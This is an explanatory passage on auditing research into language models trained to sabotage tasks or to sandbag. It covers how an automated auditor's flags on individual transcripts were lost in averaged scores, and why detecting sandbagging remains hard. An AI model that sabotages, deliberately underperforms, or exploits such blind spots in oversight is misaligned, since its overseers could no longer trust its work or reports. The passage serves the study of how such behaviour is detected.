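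The automated auditor had in fact found the other two. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost in the overall summary and averages. For example, if ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04. The researcher looked at the highest-scoring transcripts and saw that a few were far more serious than the erratic behaviour that all five models showed. The saboteurs had no training in concealment and sometimes stated their aim outright, which made the task easier. However, the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the saboteurs stood out less.

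A harder contest involved sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concludes that detection is "still best performed by humans", but warns that a single team examining ten models can't provide a reliable detection rate. Several methods showed promise only after the researchers revealed which models were sandbagging. Knowing the answer makes it much easier to see which clues mattered, so a fair test of human judgement needs new investigators and new models each time.
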